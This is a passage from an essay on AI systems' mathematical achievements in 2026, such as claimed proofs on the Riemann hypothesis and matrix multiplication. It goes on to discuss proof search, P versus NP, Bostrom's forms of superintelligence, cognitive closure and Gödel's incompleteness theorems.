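The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is one of two results that show how the model got past old obstacles. It rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8, and Alpöge drew on it in his own work. The number theorist Frank Calegari said "no one ever imagined [it] would be proved without also getting RH", the full Riemann hypothesis. The paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI says that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have cost far more than the average.

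The other result is the model's 62-page proof that no single algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation like y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by finding a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula.

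### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method needs only about n^2.81 operations when applied to blocks within blocks of a larger matrix. By 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the improvements since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

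OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. A preprint of 2 October shows that 9/4 is achievable, and a 111-page preprint of 24 November shows that no lower exponent is. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists several people who found their own proofs of the October result or extended it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that result for human readers. The Lean version covers the exact exponent for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent, at least over infinite number systems such as the real numbers.

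Unlike a counterexample, the November half has to rule out every possible algorithm that would beat 9/4. Earlier lower bounds had never exceeded a fixed multiple of n². The proof supposes that such an algorithm exists and uses it to shrink certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, until they are smaller than a separate theorem allows. To do this, the paper assigns each tensor (a grid of numbers that can have more than two dimensions) a value that behaves like a distance. For matrix multiplication, the critical arrangement looks like a tripod with three equal arms, and its geometry gives the figure of 9/4.

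### Do machines build theory?

The best argument that machines were still behind appeared in August 2026 on the website of Bruce Schneier, a security technologist. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorts AI's successes into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It puts the Jacobian map in the first group and the unit distance result in the second, although that result is also a counterexample. The essay argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to disprove Erdős's conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that no such expert had a reason to try. It describes AI as good at recombining ideas but weak at building "any deep and sustained new theory".

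OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and one of the ten continued work by the computer scientist Henry Yuen. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and gets further by using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew collectively. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admits, in a post quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company also tried other major problems without success.

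Much of what came later still fits the essay's second category. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis result does, according to its own paper. The Riemann proof arguably does too, since it adapts Stepanov's method with theta lifts, which mathematicians already had, but it recombines ideas on a far larger scale than the essay described. The lower bound of 9/4 is the hardest to fit because its prices and distances look like a new framework. On 30 November, Maier described the argument as long and new and left it to experts in algebraic complexity to judge. Mathematicians usually want a theory to solve problems other than the one it came from, and this one was less than two weeks old in early December.

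There may also be no sharp line between combining known methods and building theory. Litt told Epoch AI that a new technique is arguably a matter of "taking 100 different things and putting them together", and that one ingredient is time. On that view, machines were already some way towards building theory when they combined two or three known methods, and the Riemann proof took them much further. The essay's claim about sustained theory still holds, but only barely, and the essay warned that the distinction might not last very long.

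### Uneven abilities and similar minds

Litt also expressed doubts in the same interview, before any of these results appeared. He found the models good at inequalities but poor at number theory and algebraic geometry, and said they could not do anything that takes a person six months. He noted that there were only three or four good models, which varied much less than people do and tended to solve the same problems.

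Number theory is no longer a weakness for machines, which have proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and then the full Riemann hypothesis. They are also no longer limited to problems a person could solve within six months, unless Navier–Stokes was such a problem. Their standing in algebraic geometry is less clear. They found the Jacobian counterexample, but in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in the field, which Maier attributes to a sign error.

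The lack of variety is harder to dismiss. All the major results of 2026 in this section came from the models of two companies. Ten thousand agents running on the same model may well miss the same ideas. OpenAI's staff had to encourage different groups to try different approaches, which mathematicians as a profession do without being prompted.

### Which mathematicians have lost to a machine?

The machines easily outperform a single ordinary expert at settling a stated problem. Few mathematicians could fully solve 234 open problems in a lifetime, let alone problems spread across most of mathematics.

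Machines have also beaten the best experts on unit distances and matrix multiplication, which leading specialists had worked on for decades. A model settled the unit distance problem with almost no help. Everyone else in the profession had failed on these problems too, so machines have beaten the whole profession on them. Nothing in the previous fifty years suggested that people would solve either problem in 2026, though they might have.

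None of this means that machines can prove everything mathematicians can. To test that, you would give a machine the theorems that people proved this year and see how many it could prove without seeing their proofs. The test in February was like this, since the eleven mathematicians had already solved the ten problems and kept their proofs private. The machines did not solve them all, though much stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI's failure on most of its 4,000 problems doesn't help answer the question, because people hadn't solved those either.

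In all of these victories, machines answered questions that people had asked, in some cases before computers were common. No comparable test has yet measured how well machines choose which questions to ask.

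## Can speed alone find the proofs that people find by insight?

One obvious explanation for the machines' victories in 2026 is that they try more ideas than people have time for. The July 2026 essay *Brute intelligence* describes how Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, got ChatGPT to disprove a conjecture. He told it to "do a breakthrough", then sent three more messages, mostly telling it to keep searching. The essay suggests that such a machine needn't be smarter than mathematicians, only faster: "if it's fast enough, what's the difference between that and smarter?" The answer depends on how the machine searches and whether there is a deadline.

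### Trying every proof

You can look for a proof without any mathematical ability. Choose a formal system and a statement, and program a computer to do this:

1. List every string of one symbol, then every string of two symbols, then three, and so on.
2. Run a proof checker on each string.
3. Stop when the checker accepts a string as a proof of the statement.

An exhaustive proof search goes through every string of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof of the statement. There are only finitely many strings of each length, so the program reaches every string eventually. If the statement has a proof, the program will find it. If there is no proof, the program runs forever, and you can't tell from watching it whether it will find a proof later.

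As *How good are humans at mathematics?* points out, this kind of search is enough in principle to prove any provable theorem. Apart from the checker, the program might take twenty lines of code. Yet it can prove everything that Euclid, Riemann and all living mathematicians could ever prove from the same axioms. Nobody who reasons within a formal system is fundamentally stronger than this program. (People can also adopt new axioms, but then they are working in a different system.)

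In practice the program is useless. Suppose the system has 100 symbols, about as many as a keyboard, and the shortest proof is 1,000 symbols long, about a third of a page. There are 100^1000 = 10^2000 strings of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom checked 10^20 strings a second for 10^18 seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would check only 10^118 strings.

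Better hardware hardly helps. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by 100, so a computer a million times faster can search proofs only three symbols longer. The shorter version of the Riemann proof has about 76,000 lines. Even if each line held a single symbol, there would be 10^152,000 strings of that length, so Claude did not find the proof by trying every string.

### What good judgement is worth

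A less wasteful program would take only steps that the rules allow, and could also skip those that look hopeless. If b options remain at each step, the program has b^1000 paths to try for a proof of 1,000 steps. Computer scientists call b the branching factor. It is an average, so it needn't be a whole number. If there is usually one sensible next step, but about one step in seven offers two, b is about 1.1. If only one step in 70 offers two, b is about 1.01.

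In 1,000 steps, a searcher at 1.1 faces about 138 two-way choices, which make about 10^41 paths, while a searcher at 1.01 faces about 14 choices and only about 21,000 paths. A machine that tried a billion paths a second would need about 8 × 10^24 years to get through the 10^41, but a person who spent an hour on each of the 21,000 could try them all in about ten years of full-time work. The searcher at 1.1 would have to be about 10^37 times as fast as the one at 1.01 to make up for its worse judgement with speed alone.

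| Options left at each step | Paths for 1,000 steps | Extra steps gained from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^2000 | 3 |
| 2 | 10^301 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 × 10^41 | 145 |
| 1.01 | 21,000 | 1,388 |

The last column shows that speed helps a searcher more when it has good judgement. A millionfold speed-up barely helps exhaustive search, but at 1.01 it lets the searcher find proofs more than twice as long.

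Insight can also mean seeing which intermediate results to prove. Suppose a mathematician guesses nine that split the 1,000 steps into ten stretches of 100. With an average of 1.1 options per step, each stretch has about 14,000 paths, so all ten together take about 140,000 attempts instead of 10^41. The hard part is guessing intermediate results that are true and that lead to the theorem.

These figures hold only if the right step is always among the options the searcher keeps. Someone who is certain a method can't work will never find the proof that uses it, at any speed. A careful searcher could guard against this by spending a tenth of the time on exhaustive search. That would guarantee success eventually, but the search might again have to go through 10^2000 strings.

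*How good are humans at mathematics?*, written in the time of GPT-4, argues that a language model needn't be very smart to do mathematics well. It only has to guess the next step of a proof accurately enough to keep the branching factor low. The essay predicted that this would happen soon, and it did. By June 2026 an AI system from Google was combining a language model's guesses with formal proof search. *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job* (Clark, 2026) reports that the system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

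*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* similarly attributes the Jacobian counterexample to an intuition acquired in training and a great deal of computation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. The table suggests that computation helps only when the intuition is already fairly good.

### Gödel's letter

In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, 1956), the logician Kurt Gödel asked how far a machine could cut down the search for a proof if it used the best possible method.

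Gödel considers a machine that takes a formula F and a number n, and determines whether F has a proof n symbols long. Let Ψ(F, n) be the number of steps the machine needs, and let φ(n) be the largest value of Ψ(F, n) over all formulas F. Gödel asks how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine. For a machine that searches exhaustively through proofs written in an alphabet of 100 symbols, φ(n) grows at least as fast as 100^n.

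Let φ(n) be the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only like n or n², a machine could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that if the machine found neither a proof nor a disproof, there would be no point in thinking more about the question. If φ(n) were 1,000n², for example, a machine performing a billion steps a second would need less than twelve days to settle whether a statement has a proof of a million symbols, while an exhaustive search would have to go through 10^2,000,000 strings.

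Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows this slowly. He could prove only that it grows at least in proportion to n, and he knew of other problems where a clever method cuts the work just as drastically. He wondered whether testing if a number is prime was another. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it was, with a method whose number of steps stays below a fixed power of the number of digits.

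Computer scientists now state a closely related question in terms of two classes of problem. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the input. Long multiplication is in P. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP* (Wigderson, 2009) gives the example of finding two smaller numbers whose product is 1,541. You might have to try quite a few divisors, but if someone suggests 23 and 67, you can check by multiplying. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem, another of the Millennium problems, is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that whenever solutions are easy to check, they are also easy to find.

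Finding a proof of limited length is in NP, because proofs are easy to check. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. So φ(n) stays below some fixed power of n if and only if P = NP. Gödel had good reason to ask for a tighter bound, since if φ(n) grew as n^100, finding a proof of 1,000 symbols could still take 10^300 steps.

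The letter came to light only around 1989. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, says the letter's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Most computer scientists now believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean Gödel's hope was mistaken, but they are a long way from proving it. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) explains that a proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including bizarre ones that don't appear to search for anything. As of June, nobody could rule out even an algorithm that solves satisfiability, a standard problem in NP, in about n² steps.

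### Can creativity be automated?

Avi Wigderson, a computer scientist, reads P versus NP as a question about creativity. If P = NP and the running time grows only as a small power of the input's length, a short program could take any mathematical statement and a page limit, and quickly find a proof within that limit if one exists. He writes that people find this hard to believe because a discovery like Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem seems to take a talent that few people have, while many more can appreciate the result.

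He gives the example of packing suitcases into the trunk of a car, which is as hard as any problem in NP. A computer can translate the question of whether Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof of a given length into a list of suitcase sizes, and translate a successful packing back into a proof. A fast method for packing every trunk would therefore also find proofs quickly.

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, replied to Wigderson in June 2009 with *Opinion 100* (Zeilberger, 2009), which calls Wigderson's view a form of "human supremacy". Zeilberger agrees that P ≠ NP, but doesn't see what that has to do with whether a computer could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He argues that Wiles used heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to), and that computers would learn these too and then do much better than people. He thinks most things would remain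 beyond both people and computers, such as the exact number of 100-by-100 Latin squares (grids in which each of 100 symbols appears once in every row and column).

Zeilberger is right that P ≠ NP would mean every fast method of finding proofs misses some statements that have reasonably short proofs. That would apply equally to Claude's method and to Wiles's, as long as brains can't do anything that computers couldn't do about as efficiently. The two methods may well fail on different statements, and P ≠ NP wouldn't settle which succeeds more often on the statements that mathematicians care about.

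But Wigderson doesn't deny any of this. He describes the brain as an efficient computing device, and infers that any problem a brain has solved must be efficiently solvable. He is asking about "complete, universal creativity", the ability to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to recognise, and no person has that. *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), a post on the blog *in theory* replying to an earlier essay by Zeilberger, made the same distinction. Creating something good takes much more effort than appreciating it, whether the creator is a person or an algorithm.

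Wigderson goes too far when he writes that scientists, engineers and mathematicians don't need to look for new jobs if P ≠ NP. A machine could miss infinitely many theorems and still find every theorem that a mathematician would find, only sooner. Zeilberger's prediction has held up better, although he allowed two hundred years for it to come true.

### Hard in general, easy in particular

Another difficulty is that P versus NP is about infinite families of problems, while mathematicians usually work on one problem at a time. In *Opinion 76*, Zeilberger (2006) complained that, for this reason, the theory doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis. Once somebody has a proof, a program that stores it and prints it on request is a fast algorithm for that one question. We can't use a theorem about the general case to determine how hard that proof was to find.

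The philosophers Dean and Naibo argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* that deciding what follows from a set of axioms is extremely hard in general, even in some very simple systems. For example, in the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, even the shortest proofs of some short statements are impractically long. They conclude that significant open questions will remain hard to settle despite advances in AI.

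Dean and Naibo wrote before the results of 2026, and they said that enough successes on the questions people care about would count against their view. At the time, machines had mostly settled questions of the form "Is there a number with this easily checked property?", which a computer can answer by trying numbers until one works. Dean and Naibo knew of no famous statement of the form "Every number has this property" that a machine had proved. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in that form, as a limit on the error in the prime count. Checking the numbers one by one would never finish, but a proof is finite and can cover them all at once. Claude helped to find such a proof, so the hardness of the general problem was a poor guide to this case.

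People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a problem has become easy because an algorithm for it is fast in theory. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about satisfiability that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains satisfiability using switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and you satisfy the rule by putting at least one of the three in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of all the switches satisfies every rule. With 10 switches there are about 1,000 settings, and each additional switch doubles the number.

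The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this exponential growth. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n switches. That grows more slowly than any true exponential, such as 1.001^n, but much faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm saves no effort on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (switches and rules), because it tries all the settings. No computer could store a larger input, so although the refutation is a major theorem, nobody will ever solve a satisfiability problem faster by running this algorithm.

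Practical progress has come from heuristics instead. Computational Complexity uses the name "Optiland" for a world in which people get most of the benefits of P = NP even though P ≠ NP, and argues that AI has brought us there. Whether P equals NP is still an open question. Aaronson noted that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's hundreds of results in October, "surely not for lack of trying".

### Is a fast enough reasoner more capable?

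Speed alone can let a computer find a proof by a deadline that a person would miss, even if the computer's ideas are no better. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, so a simulated Wiles running a hundred times faster would need less than a month. In this sense, the answer to the question in *Brute intelligence* is that there is no difference.

The speed a computer needs depends on its judgement. The simulated Wiles has Wiles's judgement, so a hundredfold speed-up is plenty. Exhaustive search has no judgement, so to be sure of finding a 1,000-symbol proof within a year, it would have to check about 3 × 10^1992 strings a second. No physical computer will ever be that fast, so in practice speed alone can't make exhaustive search good at mathematics.

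Speed helps most when known methods are enough to find a proof but people have stopped looking for it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that students and experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Sutherland expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to such problems. A fast machine with ordinary judgement could do well on them by trying ideas that nobody had tried.

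The answer also changes if you limit something other than time. If each reasoner gets a million steps instead of a year, the simulated Wiles gets exactly as far as the original, and only better judgement can make one reasoner more capable than another. A budget in dollars falls between these two cases, because a faster machine may or may not be cheaper per step.

With no limits at all, Wiles, the simulation and the twenty-line program would all prove the same theorems from the same axioms, provided that none of them permanently ruled out a step. Better judgement would not make any of them more capable than the others, although the program would take vastly longer.

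## Could a machine have ideas that no person could follow, however long they had?

With unlimited time, even a twenty-line search program finds every theorem that follows from its axioms, and a person could carry out the same search. But a person can find a proof this way without understanding it. A machine might still surpass people by having ideas they could never understand, even if it spent centuries explaining them.

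### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom divides minds that greatly outperform people into three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is a simulated brain that runs at ten thousand times the normal speed and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. One example is the population of a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

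Bostrom says the intelligence of a quality superintelligence would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. He doesn't think speed or numbers can explain the gap between us and these animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and chimpanzees don't acquire most human abilities even with intensive training.

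*Cognitive Capacity* describes Noam Chomsky's example of rats, which can learn to run very complicated mazes but can't learn one in which they must turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on through the primes. Extra speed probably wouldn't help. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, makes this point about a dog whose mind is copied into a computer: "it will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

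But a rat can't work out the rule for this maze, and nobody can tell it the rule either. People often have only the first problem. Suppose you had to turn right when the next decimal digit of π was odd and left when it was even (right, left, right, right, right, left...). You could run that maze for years without spotting the rule, but you would understand it as soon as somebody told you. So a machine that finds ideas we would never have found may still be able to explain them to us.

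Bostrom also claims that each form of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book, describes the three forms as differing in direct reach but having the same indirect reach. Bostrom says present-day people also have this indirect reach, provided that we eventually build some form of superintelligence.

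If he is right, no theorem is available only to a quality superintelligence. A fast mind of ordinary human quality could build one and ask it for the proof, and a slow mind could do the same later. A better mind would therefore get the same results, only sooner. But the builders might not be able to understand the proof. Anthropic's staff built Claude, and Alpöge still hadn't mastered large parts of the Riemann proof when he released it.

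Bostrom accepts in a note that all three forms of superintelligence can compute the same things as an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper. A reader in the discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* asks whether a quality superintelligence then differs from a very fast one. Bostrom answers that he cares about what a mind can do with limited memory in a reasonable time. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out a Turing machine's instructions, he writes, but presumably couldn't win a Fields Medal. So he claims that a quality superintelligence would be more capable than people in practice, but not that it could compute things they couldn't with unlimited time and paper.

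### Deutsch's universal explainers

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be intrinsic limits to what people can understand about the universe, according to Gizmodo's *Are there phenomena in the universe that will always be beyond human comprehension?* David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, disagrees. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that whatever can be explained, a person can understand, given enough time and memory. He set out most of the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, and it has four premises:

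1. A brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory.
2. People can overcome those limits by using whatever technology makes a machine faster or gives it more memory.
3. If an ability such as mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain, that part is also a computer. An artificial device that sent the same signals could do its job for someone who lacked it.
4. No explanation is open only to superhuman minds. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says that believing in such explanations amounts to believing in the supernatural.

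Most computer scientists would accept the first premise, but limits on memory may matter a good deal. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch points out that a real computer behaves like a universal one as long as it doesn't run out of memory. A person trying to understand an enormous proof might well run out. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory as easily as Deutsch supposes.

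The second and third premises are also true of apes. Deutsch tells Patel that an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. In this sense apes "can" understand number theory. If people can understand a machine's ideas only in this sense, they may first need an equally drastic operation, and most of us would say that the original person couldn't follow the ideas.

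Deutsch therefore has to assume that people, unlike apes, already have the right program, and in his book he does so tentatively. To him, the abilities that make people explainers seem to have arrived in a single jump, and he knows of no plausible argument that some minds have only part of the set. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) rejects such a jump and concludes that, apart from complex language, human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from that of many animals. If so, Bostrom's comparison with animals is weaker too.

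Patel also points out that more than a fifth of American adults score so low on a literacy survey that they can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says that all of them except those with brain defects could learn to explain quantum computing, although they might first have to absorb a great deal of unfamiliar culture. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. He may be right, but he could give the same answer however many people failed to learn something, so it is hard to see what would count against it.

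### Doing it by hand

A simpler argument starts from the fact that a computer program is a finite list of instructions. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry them out one at a time, copying any random choices the program makes. So a person could eventually write out any proof a machine prints.

A processor that performs a billion steps a second performs 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person performing one step a second, without sleep, would need about 114,000 years to do the same number.

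The argument shows that people and machines can reach the same proofs, given unlimited time and paper. It also applies to checking proofs, because a proof checker is a program too. But this is a weak kind of equality, because carrying out instructions takes very little understanding.

Suppose somebody gives you a row of strokes and tells you to cross them out two at a time. If one stroke is left at the end, you write A, and otherwise you write B. You will sort odd numbers from even ones without a mistake, even if you don't know that the strokes stand for numbers. You won't learn from this why two odd numbers always add up to an even one. (Each has one stroke left over, and the two leftover strokes make a pair.)

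Someone who worked through all of Claude's computations on the Riemann hypothesis by hand would write down the whole chain of theta lifts. They might learn a great deal of number theory on the way, or they might never find out that the chain had anything to do with primes. The pencil-and-paper argument doesn't show which would happen, because it holds even if the person learns nothing.

### Four or five things at once

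People can hold only about four or five items in mind at a time. Bostrom suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people can only work towards through slow calculation. A reader in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* replies that working memory is rather like a sheet of paper at your side, which we more or less already have. Paper does preserve all the items, but someone who looks at five of them at a time may never notice a relationship among twenty.

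Mathematicians deal with this by packing more into each item. Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose in *Symbols and mental programs* that people have several internal languages that compress what they perceive, including one for mathematics. Each language combines a small set of symbols, then combines those combinations. For example, 1001001001001001 is hard to remember as sixteen digits but easy as "100 five times, then 1".

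Definitions do this on a much larger scale. Suppose every definition combines four earlier ones. After ten layers, one word can stand for 4¹⁰ basic symbols, about a million, and after twenty layers, about a trillion. The reader never has to think about more than four things at once. Lemmas (intermediate results proved on the way to a theorem) do the same for arguments, because once you have proved a lemma, you can use its one-line statement and forget the proof.

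This works only if there is some pattern to compress, and most long strings have none. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million 0s and 1s can be described by a string more than ten digits shorter, because there are too few of these shorter strings to describe them all. A machine could in principle find a proof with almost no pattern, which no definitions or lemmas would make much shorter. Each step would still be easy to check, and it isn't clear that the machine would have an idea that people lacked, rather than just a very long proof.

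Bostrom says the problems that need quality superintelligence tend to be ones that "do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps", so nobody can solve them piece by piece. That description fits mathematics badly, because a formal proof consists entirely of steps that somebody can verify independently. It fits the search for a proof better, since mathematicians often can't tell whether half an approach is any good until they have the other half. This is a reason to think a machine might find proofs we wouldn't, but we could still go through them a step at a time afterwards.

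### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans will never be able to understand some facts. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of this view, gives the usual example of a dog, which will never understand prime numbers.

McGinn's best-known examples of human cognitive closure are consciousness and free will, but *Cognitive Closure Generalized* also lists "mathematical closure" and "logical closure". Mathematical closure mainly concerns things that are infinite or that we cannot survey, such as endless decimals and unsolved conjectures. Logical closure is our tendency to lose track of an argument as the premises and deductions pile up. McGinn thinks evolution gave us only the abilities whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks, and denies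 that the intellect is a universal machine.

None of these examples is an idea that can't be broken down. An unsolved conjecture may just lack a proof, as the Riemann hypothesis did until November. Neither a person nor a machine can write out all the digits of π, but a short formula determines every one of them. People can keep track of a long argument by writing it down and splitting it into lemmas.

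*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) raises a different worry, that human mathematics may be deeply limited because people formulate it in human language. This seems wrong for proofs, at least those a computer can print, because anything a computer prints can be translated into 0s and 1s, which people can read. The worry makes more sense for concepts, since a person could have every line of a proof and still lack the concept that led a machine to it.

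Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, separate these two problems. We are representationally closed to something if we could never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed if we could never grasp that theory intuitively, even with it in front of us. They accuse McGinn of arguing for psychological closure and concluding that we are representationally closed. They note that a mathematician can handle infinity in equations while struggling to grasp what infinite space or time would be like.

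For machine proofs, the pencil-and-paper argument deals with most of the first problem, because people could always produce the proof. Vlerick and Boudry wouldn't call copying symbols understanding, which they think also requires a connected web of accurate beliefs about the subject. The second problem remains, but people sometimes gain a missing intuition later. Mathematicians calculated with the square root of −1 for more than two centuries before they had a good picture of it. Now students learn to think of multiplying by it as a quarter-turn.

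### What would count as evidence?

A proof that baffles everyone wouldn't be enough to show that a machine has such ideas, because there may be no idea behind the proof. In chess, for example, computers have worked out the best play in every position with seven pieces or fewer by going backwards from checkmate, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Strong players can see no plan in long stretches of these wins, and the computer isn't following one, because it just looks up each move in a table.

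Better evidence would come from an idea that machines could reuse. Suppose a machine proved a theorem and explained how it had found the proof, and other machines that read the explanation became much better at related problems. Suppose also that mathematicians studied the explanation for decades, invented new notation for it and had the machine answer all their questions, but could only check the proof line by line and never improved at those problems. That would suggest that the explanation contained something people couldn't absorb.

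If mathematicians failed to follow a machine's idea, that wouldn't be conclusive, because they might succeed in the following century. But a single person who succeeded would refute the claim that nobody could.

So far, people have made good progress in understanding the machine proofs of 2026. Tao found a geometric explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, although part of it still puzzles him, and Shpilka wrote an exposition of the first half of the matrix multiplication result. The Riemann proof is harder, but it has been public for only two weeks. Nobody has yet described a mathematical idea that a machine can use but that people have seriously tried and failed to learn.

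### In a lifetime, or ever?

There are certainly proofs that no person can follow in a lifetime, such as the first version of the Riemann proof, which would take about a century to check by hand. Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence supports this kind of claim, since he explicitly means reasonable time and finite memory. McGinn's mathematical examples do too, except for the infinite ones, which are beyond machines as well.

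The claim that no person could ever follow an idea is much stronger, and Rees and McGinn haven't shown that it is true of any mathematical idea. McGinn writes that we are closed "de facto not de jure", as a matter of biology rather than logic, so a different brain might do better. Deutsch hasn't shown that the claim is false either. His argument about hardware shows at most that somebody could turn a person into a mind that understands the idea. The pencil-and-paper argument shows only that an unaltered person could write out the proof and check it. Vlerick and Boudry say that they haven't ruled out closure in general.

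One way to make the stronger claim true is to require a person to hold the whole idea in their head at once. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory stores about a billion bits. Other estimates are far higher, but all are finite. An idea whose shortest description exceeded that capacity would never fit, however long the person lived. But this is a very demanding standard. Even mathematicians who understand Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem remember only the main steps and look up the rest.

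## Can one reasoner prove theorems that another never could?

Given enough time, reasoners with the same axioms could prove the same theorems by searching through every possible proof. So if one can prove a theorem that another never could, it must accept something that the other doesn't. A machine might therefore beat human mathematicians by starting from better axioms, even if people could always follow its ideas.

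Let Th(R) be the set of statements that a reasoner R would prove with unlimited time and paper. B is fundamentally stronger than A if Th(B) contains a statement that Th(A) doesn't. By this definition, two reasoners can each be fundamentally stronger than the other if each can prove something the other can't. An inconsistent reasoner would count as fundamentally stronger than almost anyone, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The comparison is therefore only interesting between sound reasoners, who prove nothing false.

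### Gödel's two theorems

The standard formal system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. It has a few axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Euclid's theorem about primes follows from these axioms, as does most of the number theory in an undergraduate course.

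In 1931 Gödel published two theorems about Peano arithmetic and systems like it. In their modern form they apply to any formal system T that meets three conditions:

- A program can list T's axioms.
- T can prove the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.
- T is consistent.

The first theorem is that T can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. The second is that T can't prove its own consistency. *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng, 2020) explains that Gödel's proof of the first theorem assumed slightly more than T's consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

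The first theorem requires all of these conditions. The usual axioms for addition without multiplication are enough to prove or disprove every statement that involves only addition. If you took all the true statements about whole numbers as axioms, you could prove or disprove every statement about whole numbers, but no program can list those axioms. And an inconsistent system proves every statement.

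Gödel began by giving every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a document as a long string of 0s and 1s. "This is a proof in T of that statement" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which T can prove or refute by calculation. "T is consistent" becomes the claim that no number is the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1.

He then constructed a statement G that refers to its own code number. An English version, adapted from an example by the philosopher W. V. Quine, shows how a sentence can do this without using the words "this sentence":

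> "Has no proof in T when it follows its own quotation" has no proof in T when it follows its own quotation.

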